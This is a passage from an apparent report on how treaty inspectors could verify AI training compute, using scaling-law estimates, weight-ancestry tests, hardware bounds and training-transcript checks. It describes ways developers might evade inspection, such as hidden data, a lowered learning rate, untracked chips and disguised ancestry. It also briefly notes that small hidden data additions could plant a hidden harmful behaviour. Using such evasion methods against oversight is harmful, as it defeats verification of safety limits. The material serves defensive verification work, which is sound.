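The head start also fades for enlarged models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers took OLMo-1B, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and converted it into a mixture of eight experts with two active. The converted model was better at first than a model of the same design trained from scratch, but the second model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to lead at around 600 billion. By then, an estimate based on the converted model's performance would have been roughly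 right for the compute used after conversion but would have missed almost all the compute used on the earlier 2 trillion tokens.

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the more data the dense model was trained on, the less the converted model gains from further training, so with a large enough budget it is more efficient to start from scratch. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports a similar effect for continued training and for other ways of enlarging a model. An inspector therefore can't subtract a fixed allowance for inherited weights, because their value depends on how long developers trained the model before and after copying them.

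Better conversion methods can prolong the advantage. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) resets some of the copied weights to random values so that the experts can diverge. The resulting model, with 5.9 billion active parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter dense model while using about a quarter of its training FLOP. Part of that saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design rather than the copied weights.

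### Tests of shared ancestry

An inspector needs to know whether a model started from existing weights, because copied weights can make a small run look like a large one. Zhu and colleagues developed tests that compare two models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and the random initial weights determine which unit takes on which role. Models that start from the same weights tend to keep similar units in the same positions, even after long separate training. One test pairs the units in each layer of one model with those in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then checks whether paired units are in the same positions. It combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the two models had started independently.

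Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. For all 69 related pairs, their two main tests gave p-values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. They detected that Llemma descends from Llama 2, even after Llemma's 750 billion tokens of further training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2-70B.

The inspector chooses the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 1 per cent, comparing a suspect model with 100 unrelated candidates would produce about one false match. A threshold of one in a billion would almost eliminate false matches and would still have caught all 69 related pairs. The rate of missed related pairs is less certain, because the 21 models belong to only six family trees.

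Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms by training two OLMo models on the same data by the same method, but with different initial weights and a different data order. Their tests gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.93, far above those for related models, so similar training alone did not make the models look related.

This version of the test requires both models to have the same design, so it can't be used on most pruned or enlarged models. Zhu and colleagues made a second test for models of different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee on false positives, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be. They used it to identify which Llama 3.1-8B layers Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models, and to match layers of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth to layers of its parent.

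In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare two models' weights without running either model. In two sets of small models, with 52 and 45 pairs, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The method also correctly classified ten public models as related or unrelated to LLaMA-2. But it works only when both models have the same number and width of layers, and its error rate depends on how many unrelated models are available for calibration. With seven, the smallest p-value it can guarantee is one in eight. To reach 1 per cent, an inspector would need 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and that many may not exist for an unusual design.

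Heavy pruning can defeat tests based directly on weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares patterns in how models relate tokens to one another, and it found similarity scores of at least 0.988 for all the pruned descendants it examined. These high scores show that the method rarely misses true descendants, but not how often it would falsely match unrelated models.

An inspector without the suspect model's weights has fewer options. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that give exact p-values from a model's outputs or predictions. The tests use the order in which the possible ancestor was trained on its data, so its developer has to disclose at least part of that order. They also require either a large amount of text or retraining several models.

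Tests based on inherited weights cannot identify a teacher whose outputs trained the model. For instance, they should link R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to Qwen2.5-14B but not to DeepSeek-R1. The inspector would find 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of lineage compute and miss the other 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llemma both descend from Llama 2-7B, so they match each other. An inspector who had only those two might mistake Llemma for Vicuna's parent and add to Vicuna's estimate 3.2 × 10²² FLOP of training that it never received. Records of when developers trained and released each model can help establish the order.

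Developers can deliberately obscure a model's ancestry. Some tests resist this better than others, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check every possible disguise. Failing to find a match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

The most serious limitation is that the inspector needs the ancestor, or a close relative of it, for comparison. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that recent tests based on the mathematical structure of weight matrices also check a suspect model against a designated source. An inspector can collect every openly released model, but not one that a developer kept private, deleted or stole from another company. If a suspect model matches nothing in the collection, it may have started from random weights or from a model the inspector has never seen. To put a lower bound on the developer's own compute, the inspector would still have to rule out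 the second possibility, which can't be done from the weights alone.

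## Setting a floor and a ceiling for a disputed model

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer declares that it used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 8 billion parameters. An inspector obtains the weights, measures a loss of 1.9485 nats and uses the 2022 scaling law to estimate training compute from the loss and parameter count. As in the earlier examples, which used the same model, the estimate is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An error of 0.02 nats in the loss widens this to a range of 3.4 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The developer's figure is just below that range, and the treaty limit is inside it.

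The 6ND formula gives 6.25 trillion training tokens for the declared compute and 15 trillion for the estimated compute. Either the developer hid more than half of its training, or the model needed less compute than expected from the reference recipe. At least four training histories could have produced the same measurements.

### Four histories of one model

In the simplest history, the developer started from random weights, had no teacher model and used the reference recipe. The 2022 law predicts that such a model would have a loss of 1.972 after 6.25 trillion tokens, which is 0.023 nats above the measurement. If the inspector's error really can't exceed 0.02 nats, the declaration is false, though the gap exceeds that limit by only 0.003 nats.

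The developer may still have stayed within the limit. A run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP would have used 20.8 trillion tokens and reached a loss of 1.941, only 0.007 nats below the measured loss, so the inspector can't tell whether the run exceeded the limit. The same is true of lineage compute, which equals run compute here because the model inherited nothing. Project compute is more likely to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

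If the developer's recipe was twice as efficient as the reference, the range depends on the source of the gain. A gain entirely from better use of data halves every figure, so the range becomes 1.7 × 10²³ to 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A gain entirely from better use of parameters makes it 1.1 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Both ranges include the declared figure, so the declaration could be true, and the run would have stayed below the limit. A twofold advantage over a 2022 recipe is modest, because common estimates of progress start at about threefold a year.

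The project could still have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. In the company figures that Denain and Wu collected, total R&D compute was 2.7 to 10.4 times the compute used in final runs. For a final run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, those ratios give a total of 8.1 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁴. The ratios don't prove anything about a single model, but a developer could easily use that much compute while looking for a better recipe. Exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP this way would break a limit on project compute set at that level, but not the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits each run. Lineage compute could also exceed 10²⁴ if the better recipe relied on text written by other models.

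A strong teacher could also make the declaration true. Suppose the teacher had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it supplied its probabilities for all 6.25 trillion of the student's tokens. Running the teacher took another 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost three times as much as training the student. The run compute is still 3 × 10²³, as declared, but the lineage compute is 7.5 × 10²⁴, and so is the project compute if the developer built the teacher for this model. If the developer downloaded the teacher, the project compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, still over 10²⁴.

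It is uncertain whether a teacher could cut the student's training compute by the required factor of 2.4. The earlier example based on Apple's distillation law gave a factor of 2.6, but that student trained on only 40 billion tokens, and a teacher's advantage shrinks in longer runs.

Starting from existing weights could reduce the amount of new training in the same way, but the draft treaty's lower cap of 10²³ FLOP would then apply, and the developer's declaration would show a violation. It is therefore worth testing whether the model was built from existing weights.

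In the last history, the developer used the reference recipe but wasted a lot of compute. If it calculated every update twice, the run took 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All three quantities would then be over the limit and the declaration would be wrong by a factor of almost five, but the inspector's estimate would still be 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Waste can also be hidden when the recipe is better than the reference. A developer whose recipe was twice as efficient, but who performed four times as many operations as necessary, would also have used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

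A developer can truthfully declare fewer operations than its chips performed if the rules don't count wasted ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they recalculated many intermediate results. At the same ratio, a developer who declared 3 × 10²³ FLOP would have used 4.5 × 10²³.

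### Assumptions behind each bound

The table gives the bounds the inspector could defend for each quantity. The upper bounds assume the developer has shown the inspector 1,000 H100s and the dates it used them.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run compute | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, if the developer started from random weights, had no teacher, and used a recipe at most twice as efficient as the reference | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the run used only these chips, for at most 30 days, with 16-bit arithmetic |
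| Project compute | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on the same assumptions as for run compute | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the whole project used only these chips, for at most a year, with 16-bit arithmetic |
| Lineage compute | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, if no recipe in the lineage was more than twice as efficient as the reference; the model may have had a teacher or inherited weights | None, unless the inspector knows every ancestor, teacher and source of synthetic data, and has an upper bound for each |

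All three lower bounds also assume that the scaling law holds for a model like this and that the measured loss is at most 0.02 nats too low. The bound on lineage compute also assumes that using a teacher never reduces total compute when the teacher's own training is included, as Busbridge and colleagues found in smaller experiments.

The allowance for efficiency matters most. If the 22-fold allowance suggested earlier for a secret team from a leading laboratory were split evenly between parameters and data, the lower bound would fall to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. That is far below the developer's declared figure, so it would not contradict it.

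### Upper bounds from hardware

Since the weights don't reveal discarded operations, an upper bound has to come from evidence outside the model. The simplest upper bound, as in the *Thomson* example, assumes that the developer's chips ran at peak speed for all the time they were available. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in 30 days.

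That is more than twice the limit, so it can't show that the developer complied. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, but this is only an estimate, because the developer may have used the chips more efficiently. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

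Shavit uses the same calculation to find the smallest number of chips that could complete a run in a given time, assuming they work at full speed throughout. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days would need at least 386 H100s. If the inspector could show that this developer had only 350, the run could not have exceeded 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, including any wasted computation.

The peak speed also depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. The University of Tübingen lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100 with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures are for a mode that skips some multiplications by zero, and the normal speeds are half as high. An inspector who can't rule out 8-bit training therefore has to double the upper bound, to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

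A tighter bound requires an account of what the chips were doing. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the declared run would have kept 1,000 H100s busy for about nine days, which leaves about 21 days unexplained. The developer can provide an account by listing all the work its chips did, and the inspector then checks whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

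One version of compute accounting assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. At 50 per cent of peak speed, which developers commonly reach in training, the declared run would have used about 6,900 of the 30,000 chip-days available. In the remaining time, the chips could have performed another 10²⁴ operations. Before clearing the developer, the inspector would need to verify that other work filled most of that time.

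Assuming that the chips ran at a high speed is cautious, because it leaves more time unexplained, but it can make an honest developer look guilty. If the chips ran at 25 per cent of their peak, the declared run took 13,900 chip-days, and the inspector would treat half of those chip-days as suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such developers run their chips more efficiently.

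Electricity meters could provide another estimate of the total, though the energy used per operation varies with the type of work, temperature and other factors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared work. Chips that keep their own records could also help prove that they had not performed certain operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

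Scher and Thiergart favour a method that needs no access to the developer's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train one large model together. This would work better for a high compute limit than for the one in this dispute, because a single group of 128 H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days.

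All these methods fail if the developer has chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Just 32 hidden H100s running at full speed, or 80 at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Shavit acknowledges that older, untracked chips limit how small a run his scheme can reliably detect.

Inspectors would also need to make many random checks of known chips to detect runs this small. Shavit's example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as this developer declares. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of that size within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check an owner of 100,000 chips about 24,300 times a year. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 checks a year would be enough.

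Some proposals therefore regulate computing speed as well as total training compute. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence or monitoring above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would do so above 10¹⁸, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Hardware just below the lower threshold, equivalent to about 100 H100s, would need 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. To find hidden hardware, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

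### Checking the training records

The developer may be able to settle much of the dispute by opening its records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to check the kind of training transcript that Shavit proposes, including its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). The inspector needs to know that training on the declared data turns each checkpoint into the next, and that the developer could not have made up a different training history that ends in the same weights.

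To test the first point, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The weights won't match exactly because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the inspector repeats the segment a few times to see how much variation is normal.

Another test, which needs less compute, checks how well a model does on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues found that language models do unusually well on such text, and that this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that supposedly came just before it, the developer may have skipped that text or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data in this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the declared run, not counting any repeated training.

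The main suspicion in this dispute is that the developer trained on more data than it declared. Choi and colleagues simulated this with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. In one segment, they secretly added either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more data consisting of computer code. The memory test missed both additions, because an inspector can't test a model on text they don't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the training on the declared data gave a noticeably different result.

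If this developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, it is hiding 8.75 trillion of them, or 1.4 for every token it declared. If it spread the hidden tokens evenly, repeating almost any segment of the training run should expose them. If it put them all into a tenth of the segments, each of those segments would contain 14 hidden tokens for every declared one, and a random sample of 29 segments would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those.

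The method is weakest against small additions in a few segments. These could give a model a hidden harmful behaviour, but they could not account for a gap of almost 9 trillion tokens. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might disguise larger additions by secretly lowering the learning rate, which would make the weights move less. They leave open whether this would work without making the model worse.

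The transcript must also show that the model started from random weights, because a developer could otherwise pass off weights from an earlier run as random. Choi and colleagues would prevent this by calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash of the training data, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The inspector can repeat the calculation and check that the starting weights match. Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding data that produces a chosen set of starting weights would take an impractical number of attempts.

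A developer could instead join the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data used early in the second run. This leaves a sudden jump in the weights, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the text before the join. Adding artificial checkpoints to smooth out the jump doesn't help, because they fail the memory test.

The protection against inherited weights works only if the developer adopted it before training began. For a model trained in secret, the inspector would probably have to rely on ancestry tests instead. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data, so it could not verify the later training stages of most reasoning models.

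Later proposals add safeguards. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits cryptographically to its checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to repeat, so it can't alter them after learning which segments the auditor will check.

Baker and colleagues consider random starting weights and data order powerful defences, but note that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments. They also describe an attack that Choi and colleagues did not address, in which the supposed training code copies finished weights that the developer has hidden in the data. To counter this, inspectors could require the code to have the standard structure of a training program. But nobody knows which combination of checks would be enough, and Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

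One suggested check is whether the losses of successive checkpoints follow a scaling law. In this dispute, that check would also help explain the gap between the two figures. If the transcript is genuine and the model reached a loss of 1.9485 after 6.25 trillion tokens, the inspector no longer has to guess how efficient the training was.

Scher and Thiergart rate keeping a registry of transcripts as highly feasible within a year. They rate repeating parts of the training as only moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. The main obstacle is that both sides would have to trust a data centre with the developer's code and weights, and a government might guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The draft treaty would at least give the treaty body's technical staff restricted access to the training data of monitored runs.

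A genuine transcript would confirm the declared 3 × 10²³ FLOP of useful training but would not reveal duplicated calculations, because they leave the checkpoints unchanged. To rule those out, the inspector would still need to account for the chips' time. The transcript also leaves out discarded runs and the compute used to train any teacher model. If another model wrote some of the data, Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer for the program that generated it. The program would at least identify a teacher whose compute counts toward the lineage.

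### Wording the finding

If the developer refuses to hand over its training records, the inspector could report:

If the developer used the 2022 reference recipe, started from random weights and had no teacher, the model's measured loss gives a best estimate of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for its training run, with a range of 3.4 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴. A recipe twice as efficient could have needed as little as 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the declared 3 × 10²³ may be true, and a teacher or inherited weights could lower the figure further. Waste could put the true figure above the range, but no higher than 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer used only its 1,000 declared H100s, for at most 30 days, with 16-bit arithmetic. This evidence doesn't establish whether the run stayed within the 10²⁴ limit, and it gives no upper bound on lineage compute.
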